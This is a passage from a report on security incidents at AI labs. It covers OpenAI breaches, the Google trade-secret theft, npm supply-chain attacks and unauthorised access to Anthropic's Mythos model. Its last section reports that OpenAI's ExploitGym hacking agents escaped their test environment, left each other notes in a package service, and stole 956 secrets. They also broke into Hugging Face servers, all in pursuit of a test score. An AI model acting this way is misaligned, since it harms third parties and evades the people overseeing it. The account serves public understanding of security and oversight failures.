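The obvious objection to these measures is that they would slow research. Aschenbrenner replied that a lab which accepts a 10 per cent slowdown on its own falls behind its competitors, but that the country gains if every lab accepts it, because 90 per cent of the usual progress is better than having everything stolen. The 10 per cent figure and the assumption of total loss both favour his case. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* agrees that the labs are a long way from state-proof security, but expects that reaching it would slow research on safety and capabilities a lot. A country that lost its secrets would also still have its chips and engineers. His reply is reasonably convincing for basic measures, such as limiting who can read which documents, but much less so for the secure rooms and isolated data centres.

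Patel objected in the interview that rivals often arrive at the same idea at about the same time, and that some of a lab's advantage lies in the intuition of a few researchers, which nobody can copy onto a drive. Aschenbrenner answered with the example of the physicist Enrico Fermi, who in 1940 reluctantly withheld measurements showing that graphite could work in a nuclear reactor. German scientists had made a faulty measurement of graphite, had nothing to check it against, and turned to heavy water instead, which Aschenbrenner considered a decisive mistake. The example shows that one secret can matter enormously, but not how often that happens.

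Later events favoured Patel. According to The Washington Times (2025), Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI disclosed that the company had told senior US officials it believed it was four to six months ahead. The Chinese company DeepSeek then became the first lab outside the United States to replicate OpenAI's advance in reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Even the lead OpenAI thought it had was well short of the one or two years Aschenbrenner hoped to protect. Either theft or good research might explain how DeepSeek caught up.

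OpenAI has since complained to a House committee about another route. 24/7 Wall St.'s *China Stole OpenAI Secrets, Experts Say* (2026) quoted the company's memo, which said that people using accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had been developing ways around its access restrictions. Bloomberg, which reviewed the memo, reported that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of extracting results from American models to train its own. This does not require entering a lab's internal systems, so securing those systems would not prevent it.

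Critics also doubted Aschenbrenner's account of the race with China. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) argued that Chinese AI strategy puts long-term development first. Aschenbrenner had partly conceded this, writing that the Chinese leadership probably did not yet believe in AGI and that the labs therefore had time to improve. The objection weakens his forecast of an all-out espionage campaign, but the theft from Google happened without such a campaign.

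His date for AGI also drew doubts, including from Lawfare in 2024, and much of the urgency depends on that date. Methods go out of date, so if AGI arrives in 2040, a secret stolen in 2024 will probably have little to do with it, and the labs will have had many more years to secure the weights.

*Against Aschenbrenner* argues that describing AI as a contest of national survival helps bring about the dangerous world that Aschenbrenner claims only to describe, because it justifies extraordinary measures and a reliance on deterrence. This could be true even if all his premises about weak security are correct. The objection supports caution about military language and government projects, but it hardly justifies leaving research notes unprotected from intruders.

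Aschenbrenner also predicted that the labs would leak key AGI breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in mid-2026, and outsiders cannot tell whether he was right, because copying a file leaves the original in place. He quoted the investor Marc Andreessen, who said he assumed that China was already downloading American labs' research every night.

### July 2024

Aschenbrenner had given no details of the incident in June. On 4 July the Times reported the forum breach, which gave his warnings a concrete example, though perhaps not the incident he had meant. Morris covered the breach together with a flaw in ChatGPT's Mac application that an engineer had exposed two days earlier. The application had stored conversations unencrypted on users' computers. OpenAI fixed the flaw, which was unrelated to the theft of research.

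Matt Knight, OpenAI's head of security, told the Times that the company had begun investing in security "years before ChatGPT" and was still working to understand the risks. He defended hiring from abroad as necessary, though it "comes with some risks". His remarks included no figures or specific measures that an outsider could use to check the company's progress. OpenAI had also recently set up a Safety and Security Committee. Its members included Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency and knew how states steal secrets. He also joined the board.

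Executives at other AI companies were fairly calm. Daniela Amodei of Anthropic doubted that the theft of her company's current technology would do great harm. Aschenbrenner similarly wrote that stealing GPT-4's weights would not help China much, but he worried about the theft of later models and the methods behind them. Clément Delangue, who ran Hugging Face, a host for openly shared AI models, said it was "not crazy" to think that China would soon be ahead of the United States. If he was right, American labs would soon have less worth stealing. Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, was more cautious and said that even unlikely disasters deserve serious attention when the damage would be large enough.

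On 22 July, five U.S. senators, led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii, sent Altman 12 questions about safety, security and employment practices, with answers due by 13 August. They cited the Times' report on the breach and asked how OpenAI would stop foreign adversaries from stealing a model or research. They also asked whether employees had raised concerns about cybersecurity, which OpenAI had effectively confirmed when its spokesperson told the Times that the company appreciated Aschenbrenner's concerns. The senators did not ask why OpenAI had not reported the breach to the FBI.

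Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied before the end of the month. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reported his assurances that OpenAI applied rigorous safety protocols and that employees had ways to raise concerns. Aschenbrenner had used one of them when he took his memo to the board, and said he received a formal warning for it.

More letters followed in August. Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) wrote about OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements, citing a Washington Post report that the company had illegally barred staff from airing safety risks. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan asked about safety and the treatment of whistleblowers.

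## Attacks on staff accounts and changes to security, 2024 to 2025

On the evening of 23 September 2024, someone took over OpenAI's newsroom account on X and used it to advertise a cryptocurrency token that they falsely linked to the company. Some users could still see the posts about an hour later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI News Account on X Compromised, Sends Crypto Posts* (2024). OpenAI said it knew about the problem and was looking into it.

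Intruders had already hijacked the X accounts of at least three OpenAI employees. They briefly held the account of Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, in June 2023, and took over the account of Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, a year later. The researcher Jason Wei lost control of his account the day before the newsroom takeover. On the morning of 23 September, hours before the newsroom posts appeared, a member of the security staff posted a memo warning colleagues about the rise in takeovers, with a guide to securing their accounts.

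Bloomberg did not report how the intruders got into any of the accounts or whether they read private messages. X is a separate company's service, and nothing suggests that the takeovers gave access to OpenAI's internal systems. Readers who might have bought the token were most at risk. Even so, the newsroom takeover reflects poorly on OpenAI, because a company can secure its own official account much more easily than it can make every employee secure a personal one.

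### The phishing emails of May 2024

A more serious attempt on OpenAI's staff had come in May 2024. The suspected China-based group that posed as a ChatGPT user, which security researchers call SweetSpecter, sent phishing emails to some employees' work and personal addresses. Phishing emails are meant to trick people into opening a file or giving up a password. OpenAI learned of the emails from what it called a credible source, whose security team had seen them.

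According to OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024), each email carried a compressed folder with a Windows shortcut inside. Anyone who opened the shortcut would have seen a document listing what looked like ChatGPT error messages, while a program installed in the background let the group run commands on the computer, take screenshots and copy files. This would have given the group at least as good a starting point as the intruder who stole Dana's password.

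OpenAI's security team contacted the employees it believed the group had targeted and found that existing controls had stopped the emails before they reached work mailboxes. The company did not say what happened to the emails sent to personal addresses, which its filters would not normally cover, so its conclusion that it had blocked the emails before they reached "employee inboxes" is broader than the finding it described. OpenAI may have checked the personal accounts too, since it said the attempts failed, but it did not publish the result of any such check.

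Although the filters had worked, the tip helped OpenAI find a cluster of ChatGPT accounts, which it linked to the same group by examining the internet infrastructure behind the campaign. The people using the accounts had asked about software flaws, themes that would interest government employees, and attachment names that would not get blocked. OpenAI banned the accounts and judged that the answers had given the group only information it could have found in public sources.

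The public heard about the campaign in October, about five months after the tip. *OpenAI says China-linked group tried to phish its employees* (Fiegerman, 2024) reported that the disclosure revived concerns about Beijing's interest in stealing sensitive information. OpenAI disclosed this attack, unlike the forum breach, but a company can publicise a blocked attack with little harm to its reputation, so the disclosure is weak evidence that OpenAI would have announced a successful one.

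### The Hugging Face Spaces intrusion

Hugging Face hosts AI models and is not a frontier lab. Its Spaces platform lets developers run demonstrations of AI applications. These applications often need keys to other services. Developers store the keys as "secrets" so that visitors cannot see them.

In the last week of May 2024, Hugging Face's team detected unauthorised access to Spaces and suspected that the intruder had read some of the secrets. According to BTW Media, the company published its *Space secrets leak disclosure* on 31 May. SC Media reported that the company had already emailed the users whose tokens it had revoked. The company did not explain how the intruder got in, and ITPro's *Hugging Face issues warning after detecting 'unauthorized access' to its Spaces platform* described the number of affected users as unconfirmed.

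A thief with a Hugging Face token might be able to download the token owner's private models, or carry out a supply-chain attack by replacing a public model with a tampered copy that other people would then download. Hugging Face could cancel its own tokens but not keys that other companies had issued, so it advised users to replace any key they had stored.

To limit the damage from another theft, it also moved the secrets into a dedicated key management service, encouraged users to switch to tokens with narrower permissions, and abolished tokens that belonged to whole organisations. Abolishing those tokens also made activity easier to trace.

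Hugging Face reported the incident to law enforcement and data protection authorities within days, when it only suspected that the intruder had read the secrets. Unlike OpenAI in 2023, it told both the police and the public, though its users also needed to replace their keys.

### What OpenAI changed

In the same week, OpenAI's board formed its Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI (2024) announced on 28 May that directors Bret Taylor (chair), Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman would lead it. The committee had 90 days to make recommendations to the full board. Altman's membership was awkward because he would be helping to review decisions he was responsible for as chief executive. Nakasone joined the committee in June.

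OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that the committee would become an independent oversight body of the board, with Zico Kolter as chair. The next day, 17 September, Morris (2024) reported in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* that the chief executive had left the committee. His departure removed the most obvious conflict of interest, but a board committee still depends heavily on what the company's staff tell it.

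OpenAI formed the committee and appointed Nakasone before the Times revealed the forum breach in July, so that report cannot have prompted either decision. Aschenbrenner's warning, which had reached some directors the year before, may have contributed. NDTV reported that Dane Stuckey joined OpenAI in October 2024 as chief information security officer, the executive who manages a company's security day to day.

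The OpenAI security changes that would have made the most difference to an intruder became public in July 2025, when the Financial Times reported them, citing several people close to the company. According to SiliconANGLE's summary, *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), the company had tightened its control of sensitive information and its vetting of staff. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* added that the company was introducing biometric checks, which recognise people by features such as fingerprints, and keeping internal systems offline unless someone explicitly approved an internet connection. The offline rule was meant to stop model weights from leaking.

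Employees could now open only the projects for which they had clearance, a system OpenAI called "information tenting". An intruder who steals one researcher's account under this system gets access only to that researcher's projects. Tenting would have protected much of the discussion on an open forum like the one the hacker reached in 2023, provided employees had moved that discussion to spaces restricted by project. But researchers cleared for different projects may repeat each other's failed experiments because they cannot share results.

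According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*, OpenAI had been strengthening its security since 2024 and sped up this work after DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. The Decoder's example of tenting supports the earlier date, because it concerns the development of o1, which OpenAI released in 2024. DeepSeek was a slightly odd reason to hurry, since OpenAI accused the company of training on answers from OpenAI's models, not of entering OpenAI's systems. Perhaps DeepSeek's progress convinced OpenAI that it had determined rivals who might also try other methods.

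All of these outlets relied on the same Financial Times report, so they do not confirm one another. Much was also outside the tents, including the monorepo that researchers reached in July 2026.

### The theft from Google

Google had several controls of this kind by 2022, but one of its engineers, Linwei Ding (also known as Leon), got around them. Ding joined the company in 2019 and worked on software for its AI data centres. Google restricted the relevant documents to employees who needed them for their jobs, including Ding. Compartmentalisation limits how much an insider can take, but it can't stop him from copying documents he is allowed to read.

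The US Department of Justice's original indictment, *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024), describes the theft. Ding uploaded confidential files to a personal Google account from 21 May 2022 until May 2023. Around June 2022, a start-up in Beijing offered him a job as chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. He later founded his own company, Zhisuan, and did not tell Google about either job.

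Figures for the size of the theft vary by source and by what is counted. The first indictment mentioned more than 500 files, and the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National* raised the figure to more than 1,000. The Wire China reported that by the trial the total was more than 14,000 pages, of which prosecutors claimed 2,425 contained trade secrets.

Those secrets covered hardware and software for training models: the design of Google's own AI chips, the systems it built around chips from other companies, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. They also included a custom network card, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The charges did not include the theft of model weights. Ding told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying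 and modifying Google's technology. An expert witness for the defence found it very implausible that anyone could replicate even part of the system from the documents.

#### How Google found out

Ding evaded Google's monitoring by pasting documents into a notes application and saving them as PDFs. Matt Linton, a member of Google's security team, testified that this removed details such as the author and original folder, which the monitoring software used to recognise sensitive files. The software recorded about six million events a day, so uploads without those details were easy to miss.

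Google had less excuse for missing Ding's travels. He gave his badge to an intern, who swiped it at the office while Ding was in China raising money. Prosecutors had cited an alert for employees whose badge and internet address appeared in different places as an example of Google's precautions. According to The Wire China, Google did not flag the discrepancy. The intern testified that employees often swiped badges for one another after the company ordered them back to the office. If so, mismatches may have been so common that people stopped taking them seriously.

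The monitoring did detect Ding uploading 66 more files to another personal account in early December 2023. Some contained information about Google employees, and the security team worried that he was planning to leave and recruit colleagues. On 8 December an investigator, Bradley Fuller, questioned him by video. Ding was in China, where it was one in the morning. He said he had no other job and wanted the files as evidence of his work. He signed a statement that he had deleted all the confidential material he held, and Fuller closed the case.

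Google's worst mistake in handling the theft was relying on the suspect to search his own accounts. Its logs already contained the earlier uploads, and investigators found them when they looked three weeks later. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence official, called Google's work on insider threats "horrific". That seems harsh as a judgment of how Google handled six million daily events, but reasonable for the interview.

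An outsider whose identity is not public prompted the second investigation. At the end of December, Google learned that Ding had presented himself to investors in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. He had just resigned and had a one-way ticket to China for 7 January. Google suspended his network access within about an hour and locked his laptop the next morning, but by then he had deleted thousands of the PDFs from it.

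Google told the FBI on 5 January 2024, roughly a week after the tip and four weeks after Fuller's interview. Agents searched Ding's home the next day, and on 13 January they searched his personal accounts and found more than 500 confidential files. The public learned of the case in March, when the court unsealed the indictment.

#### What the courts decided

In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires that the thief intended or knew that his conduct would benefit a foreign government. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August for lack of evidence that Ding had such intent or knowledge, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He upheld the trade secret convictions.

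Prosecutors had relied partly on Ding's application to a government talent programme in Shanghai, in which he promised to help China build world-class computing infrastructure. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) reported that Chhabria found no indication that Ding's colleagues in China had government ties or that he meant to give the secrets to anyone in government. The case is therefore poor evidence of Chinese state spying on AI labs, although commentators had often cited it as such. It is also unclear whether any company benefited, because the prosecution offered no evidence that Ding had forwarded the documents to anyone.

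On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the judge considered the standard range of zero to six months too lenient for what he called a systematic and brazen theft. Ding must also cover Google's losses of more than $189,000 and pay a fine. The fine was $25,000 according to NDTV Profit, but $2,500 according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*.

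Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October 2026 the US government also sanctioned five Chinese entities with ties to him, Hess (2026) reported in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*.

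## Intrusions through software suppliers and contractors in spring 2026

In spring 2026, intruders reached OpenAI and Anthropic through other organisations that the companies relied on, whereas Ding had stolen from his own employer. Malware hidden in free software ran on OpenAI's machines twice within six weeks. Between those incidents, members of an online forum used a contractor's access to try out a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release.

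### How the TanStack attack worked

Programmers usually build on packages, which are ready-made code that other people maintain and often give away. They download these packages from public registries. The main registry for JavaScript, the programming language used on most websites, is npm. Packages depend on other packages, so installing one can bring in hundreds that the programmer never looks at. If an attacker publishes a tampered version of a popular package, programmers at many companies will install it themselves.

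TanStack is a family of packages for building websites. Tom's Hardware reported that programmers download the affected packages tens of millions of times a week. The attack began on 10 May 2026, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). The attacker copied the project's public code and proposed a harmless-looking change, which anyone can do. TanStack's automated checks ran the proposed code with more permissions than an outsider's code should get. This let the attacker plant malware in a cache of files that the project's automated jobs reuse to save time.

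The next day, the maintainers accepted unrelated changes, and the process that publishes new versions loaded the planted files. The malware then used this process to obtain short-lived tokens that npm accepts as proof that a release comes from TanStack, so the attacker did not need to steal the project's npm credentials. Between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC on 11 May, the malware published 84 tampered versions of 42 packages.

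The malware ran as soon as a developer installed one of these versions. It searched the machine for credentials, including Amazon and Google cloud keys, GitHub tokens and the keys developers use to log in to other computers, and sent them out over an encrypted messaging network. This program could automatically do work on every machine it reached that was similar to the search Dana's intruder made of her messages and code by hand. It was also a worm, a program that spreads itself. If the developer maintained other packages, it tried to publish tampered versions of those.

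Outside researchers spotted the tampered versions within about 20 minutes, and TanStack worked with npm to remove them. TanStack's own monitoring raised no alert. TanStack admitted that the attack could have gone unnoticed for far longer if the malware had not accidentally broken some tests.

The attackers called their campaign Mini Shai-Hulud. heise online's *Supply chain attack on TanStack* reports that the security company Socket dated the campaign's start to 29 April and suspected a group called TeamPCP. *OpenAI hit by supply chain attack linked to malicious TanStack packages* (Paganini, 2026) names TeamPCP as the attacker without qualification.

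### What the malware reached at OpenAI

On 13 May, two days after the attack, OpenAI announced that the malware had reached two employees' devices. The company said in *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) that it had seen unauthorised access to a "limited subset" of the internal code repositories those employees could open. The malware had sent out some credentials from these repositories. OpenAI did not say how many repositories were involved or whether they included its monorepo.

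The company said it had confirmed that the malware affected no other information or code in the repositories. It also found no evidence that the intrusion had exposed customer data, compromised production systems or intellectual property, or altered its software. The claim about the code is plausible because the malware was built to collect credentials and spread, not to pick out valuable research.

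The greater danger was that someone would use the stolen credentials to get back in. OpenAI isolated the affected systems, ended the users' sessions, replaced every credential in the affected repositories and temporarily restricted the release of new code. It also hired an outside forensics firm. It had found no sign that anyone had used the stolen credentials, but it had been looking for two days at most. Replacing the credentials only prevented later use, and a thief could have used them in the first few hours, so that early finding needed a later update.

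The repositories also contained the keys that OpenAI uses to sign its apps for Windows, Mac, iPhone and Android. OpenAI did not say whether these were among the credentials the malware sent out. The dedicated key service it had described in 2024 was for its research clusters, but there was equally good reason to protect the signing keys that way.

### Why Mac users had to update

A company signs an app with a private key, which is a long secret number. The signature depends on the app's exact contents, so any later change makes it invalid. A code-signing certificate links the company's name to a matching public key, which any computer can use to check the signature. A valid signature from OpenAI shows that someone with OpenAI's private key signed the app and that nobody has changed it since.

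This protection fails if somebody else gets the private key. A thief could write a program that steals passwords, sign it and pass it off as ChatGPT. OpenAI found no malware carrying its signature.

Apple has a second check, called notarisation. A developer submits an app, Apple scans it for malware, and by default macOS blocks downloaded apps that have not passed. OpenAI arranged to stop any new notarisation under the exposed certificate, so a fake app signed with it would not open unless the user overrode the block.

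OpenAI still needed to revoke the certificate, or declare it invalid, but this would also affect the genuine apps signed with it. Once OpenAI revoked it on 12 June, macOS would block new downloads and first launches of those older versions, and they would get no more updates. The company gave Mac users 30 days to install newly signed versions and said it would revoke the certificate earlier if it saw signs of misuse.

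The delay was reasonable because immediate revocation would have disrupted many genuine users to prevent a fraud that macOS already blocked by default. But the delay also gave any thief a month to target people willing to click past a security warning, and scammers are good at finding such people. OpenAI told Windows and iPhone users they did not need to do anything, but it said much less about how it would stop someone from signing a fake Windows program.

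### The warning from the Axios case

Many of OpenAI's Mac users had only just updated for the same reason. On 31 March, attackers published tampered versions of Axios, a package that programs use to exchange data over the internet. They had hijacked a maintainer's npm account, and Google attributed the attack to a North Korean group, according to The Hacker News (2026).

An automated job that OpenAI used in signing its Mac apps downloaded and ran one of the tampered versions. The job had access to the signing certificate. OpenAI disclosed this on 10 April in *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026). Based on the order and timing of the job's steps, OpenAI thought the malware probably hadn't taken the certificate, but it replaced it anyway and told Mac users to update by 8 May. The TanStack attack came three days after that deadline, so the Mac certificate exposed in May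 was presumably the replacement.

OpenAI blamed the Axios incident on its own settings. One part of the job fetched whatever code currently carried a particular label instead of a fixed version. The job also had no minimum age for new packages. A one-day minimum, for example, makes the download tool ignore anything published in the past 24 hours, which gives other people time to find malware. Researchers found the tampered TanStack versions in about 20 minutes, so even a short wait would probably have been enough.

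After the Axios incident, OpenAI sped up the introduction of minimum package ages and of software that checks where packages come from. It was still phasing them in on 11 May, and the two employees' devices did not yet have the new settings, which OpenAI said would have prevented the download.

OpenAI had therefore publicly identified a missing safeguard a month before malware reached two machines that lacked it. Changing settings gradually is sensible because a mistake can stop a whole company's engineers from working, but employees whose devices could open repositories containing signing keys should have been among the first to get the safeguard. OpenAI did not explain how it had chosen the order.

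### Mistral and the other companies

The worm also infected Mistral, a French company that builds its own AI models, and spread from there to others. The malware reached a developer's device, and soon tampered versions appeared online of the packages customers use to connect their programs to Mistral's models. Mistral (2026) said the npm versions were published late on 11 May UTC, roughly three hours after TanStack's. A Python version followed after midnight. Each was available for about three hours.

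The npm versions did no damage because they tried to run a file that did not exist. As soon as a customer's software loaded the Python version on a Linux computer, the package started a background program that collected credentials. Mistral told customers who had installed it to clean their systems and replace every credential those systems could reach.

Mistral published its notice on 12 May, a day before OpenAI, and closed its investigation on 14 May. It found no effect on its main infrastructure, so the known harm to Mistral was smaller than to OpenAI. Mistral's customers faced a greater risk than OpenAI's because installing an official Mistral package could infect their machines, whereas OpenAI found no alterations to the software it had published.

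The Record reported that the campaign affected packages tied to several AI companies. A worm can publish a tampered package under a company's name after reaching a single developer with permission to release it, so the affected packages do not necessarily mean that the attackers entered several labs.

### The unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The company said the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that only about 40 organisations would get it at first, so that they could fix their own systems. Mozilla used it to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). An attacker could use the same ability to break into unpatched software.

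On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a few people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement. The report relied on one unnamed person, who supplied screenshots and gave a live demonstration.

Longer extracts appeared in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*. The source had done contract work for a company that evaluates Anthropic's models, and had permission to use some models and software for that work. The forum was a Discord channel whose members look for information about unreleased models, partly with bots that search for details labs have left exposed online.

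The group guessed Mythos's location from the format Anthropic had used for its other models. It knew the format from data stolen from Mercor, a start-up that helps labs train their models.

Requests to a model over the internet usually include a credential and the name of the model. Suppose a contractor's credential is meant only for models A and B. If the system checks only that the credential is genuine, the contractor can also use model C by entering its name. Shane Fry of RunSafe Security told eSecurity Planet (*Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos*) that the users had reportedly got in "by just changing a model name". Anthropic has not confirmed this. If Fry is right, Anthropic was relying on nobody guessing the name when it should have checked which models each user had permission to use.

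The Mercor theft started with a supply-chain attack. According to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, TeamPCP, the group later suspected of the TanStack attack, compromised an open-source tool called LiteLLM. Another group, Lapsus$, used that compromise to get into Mercor and allegedly took about four terabytes of data. The stolen data helped the unauthorized Mythos users work out where to look, but they also needed the contractor's access, so the article's conclusion that Anthropic "was breached because of a breach at Mercor" goes too far.

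#### What the group did with the model

The source told Bloomberg that the group wanted to play with new models, not cause damage. Its members had avoided questions about cybersecurity and asked for things like simple websites, hoping that Anthropic would not notice. The source said the group could also use other unreleased Anthropic models.

The live demonstration is strong evidence that the group had access, but it could not show what the members had asked for over the previous two weeks. The source had a reason to make the group sound harmless. Anthropic may be able to check the source's account against its records of requests, but its public statement did not mention those records.

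None of the reports suggests that the group copied the model's weights. Its members could type requests to Mythos and read the answers. Anthropic could stop this by cancelling their access, but it could not have recalled a stolen copy of the weights. Even after Anthropic shut the group out, a single answer describing an unknown flaw in popular software could still have been useful to an attacker.

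#### How Anthropic found out and what it said

Anthropic told AFP that it was "investigating a report claiming unauthorized access" through the systems of an outside vendor. A small number of such vendors help with model development, according to AFP's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to Mythos AI model* (2026). The Next Web reported that Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or extended beyond the vendor's environment.

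Anthropic did not say who had made the report or when it arrived. It probably first heard about the group from Bloomberg, because it did not claim to have detected the group itself, and the group reportedly still had access when the story appeared. Anthropic might have noticed earlier and left the access open to watch the group, but its statement gives no sign of that.

If Anthropic did learn of the group from a journalist, its monitoring missed two weeks of regular use. Building simple websites may have been a sensible way to avoid detection by monitoring for dangerous requests, but it should not have worked if Anthropic was also checking who sent them. Access was limited to about 40 organisations, so Anthropic could have compared each account using Mythos with a list of approved users.

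Anthropic's reassurance about its core systems was also of limited value. The group wanted to use an unreleased model and succeeded, so it matters less that it apparently got into nothing else. In its statement, Anthropic did not address the claim about other unreleased models.

### What critics asked for and what the companies did

OpenAI gave a much fuller explanation than Anthropic, and its response to the TanStack attack met several of outsiders' demands. After the 2023 forum breach became public, the Center for AI Policy had called for AI companies to disclose breaches promptly. OpenAI disclosed the Axios incident after ten days and the TanStack attack after two. But it had little choice both times, because it needed Mac users to install new software. Its handling of a research theft that required no action from customers would better show whether its attitude has changed.

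Socket advised anyone who had installed the tampered packages to replace all their credentials immediately, and OpenAI did so across the affected repositories. InfoQ described a wider move towards checking where packages come from and isolating the systems that build software. OpenAI had begun some of this work, but not in time to protect the two employees.

Grafana Labs, a software company also hit by the TanStack attack, hired the security firm Mandiant to carry out an independent audit and gave it access to Grafana's logs. Grafana published its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) on 23 June, about four weeks after finishing its own investigation. OpenAI's notice did not name the forensics firm it had hired or include any of that firm's findings. A similar review from OpenAI could have established which repositories the malware reached and whether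 the signing keys left the company.

Anthropic was already under pressure over its security when the Mythos story appeared. Five days before the model's announcement, Axios' *Gottheimer presses Anthropic on source code leaks* (2026) described a letter from Representative Josh Gottheimer to the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Gottheimer asked why Anthropic had rolled back some of its internal safety protocols and warned that the United States would lose a national-security advantage if someone replicated Claude.

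David Lindner, head of security at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen". He thought that thousands of people at the approved companies could use Mythos, and argued that companies need to restrict access to their most important systems more tightly. The group got in through a contractor, which strengthens his argument, since more people could evidently reach the model than the official list implied.

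The advisory firm IANS noted in *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) that the group had used ordinary, well-known techniques, and it urged the labs' customers to examine AI vendors more closely. A customer following that advice would want to know whether Anthropic had since limited each contractor to specific models, but Anthropic's statement did not mention any change to contractors' access.

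Daring Fireball's *Unauthorized Users in Discord Group Had Weekslong Access to Anthropic’s Supposedly-Super-Dangerous Claude* (2026) made the harshest criticism. It argued that either Mythos was as dangerous as Anthropic claimed and the lapse was a colossal failure, or the lapse was minor and Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. The charge of failure is hard to rebut because Anthropic itself had decided that strangers should not have the model. The charge of exaggeration is weaker, since a harmless group's use of Mythos is little evidence of what a skilled attacker could do with it.

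Daring Fireball also asked why anyone should assume that Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian intelligence agencies did not have access too. Lindner was certain that China did. The April case shows one way China could have got in, by recruiting a contractor or stealing one's credentials, but it doesn't establish that China did so.

In June, the Trump administration cut off foreign access to a newer Anthropic model, Fable 5. Concerns about unauthorised Chinese access were reportedly among the reasons (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s Mythos model*). It is unclear whether the Discord group's use of Mythos contributed to those concerns.

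## OpenAI's own agents inside its systems and Hugging Face's, July 2026

Intruders in spring 2026 had reached the labs through other organisations, but the intruders in July were AI agents that OpenAI had started to test how well its models could hack. The agents escaped the closed test environment, took control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure, and broke into Hugging Face. They used software flaws and credentials they found along the way.

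There were two intrusions, one at Hugging Face and one at OpenAI. Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its systems and reported it to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. OpenAI missed both the agents' escape and their attack on Hugging Face. Its staff began to investigate only about a week later, when agents were attacking OpenAI's own servers.

The test, called ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran it with the usual safety filters off to see what the models could do without them. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, an internal research model that the company never meant to release did most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use with safeguards, also took part. The test's 898 tasks include 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. OpenAI had trained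 the research model to be persistent, and agents stuck on these tasks rarely gave up. They discovered that they could leave notes for one another in a service that supplied software packages to the test machines, and they used these notes to share what they found.

### What the agents reached

Inside OpenAI, the agents gained administrator control of a research cluster on 19 July and read 956 secrets (passwords, keys and tokens) from the service where the company stored them. They got into the service with stolen credentials. Some of the secrets belonged to OpenAI's cybersecurity monitoring tool. The agents also opened part of the research environment to internet traffic, which could have let in other intruders.

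OpenAI said that none of this affected customer data or its products. Its statement did not cover model weights or unpublished research, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of the 956 secrets would have given access to either. The agents seem to have been pursuing a test score, but someone else with such credentials might pursue something OpenAI considers valuable.

At Hugging Face, the agents ran their own commands on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. They collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts, databases and staff messaging. In less than 13 hours, they went from a single program on one server to administrator access across several groups of machines. They also altered a private code repository, though the change never reached Hugging Face's live software.

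The agents took much less from Hugging Face's customers. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) includes an account that the only customer content involved was five datasets, apparently connected with ExploitGym or a related test. According to OpenAI's report, agents also copied some private data into public datasets on the site, so a few of the files they took were briefly or partly visible to the public.

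The agents used third parties' systems and accounts along the way. A customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, had left a program open to anyone on the internet, and the agents used it as a base. Modal's chief technology officer said that Modal's own platform was never compromised (Nolan, 2026, *The runaway OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face also breached a customer*). OpenAI also found that the agents had used leaked credentials to enter four accounts on four services.

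### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI's staff or monitoring tools noticed the agents misbehaving at least three times before the attack on Hugging Face.

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw agents reach the internet when they should not have | No action is on record |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents using the message board and moving through the network | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
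| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of the package service | OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the service and told its maker about a flaw |

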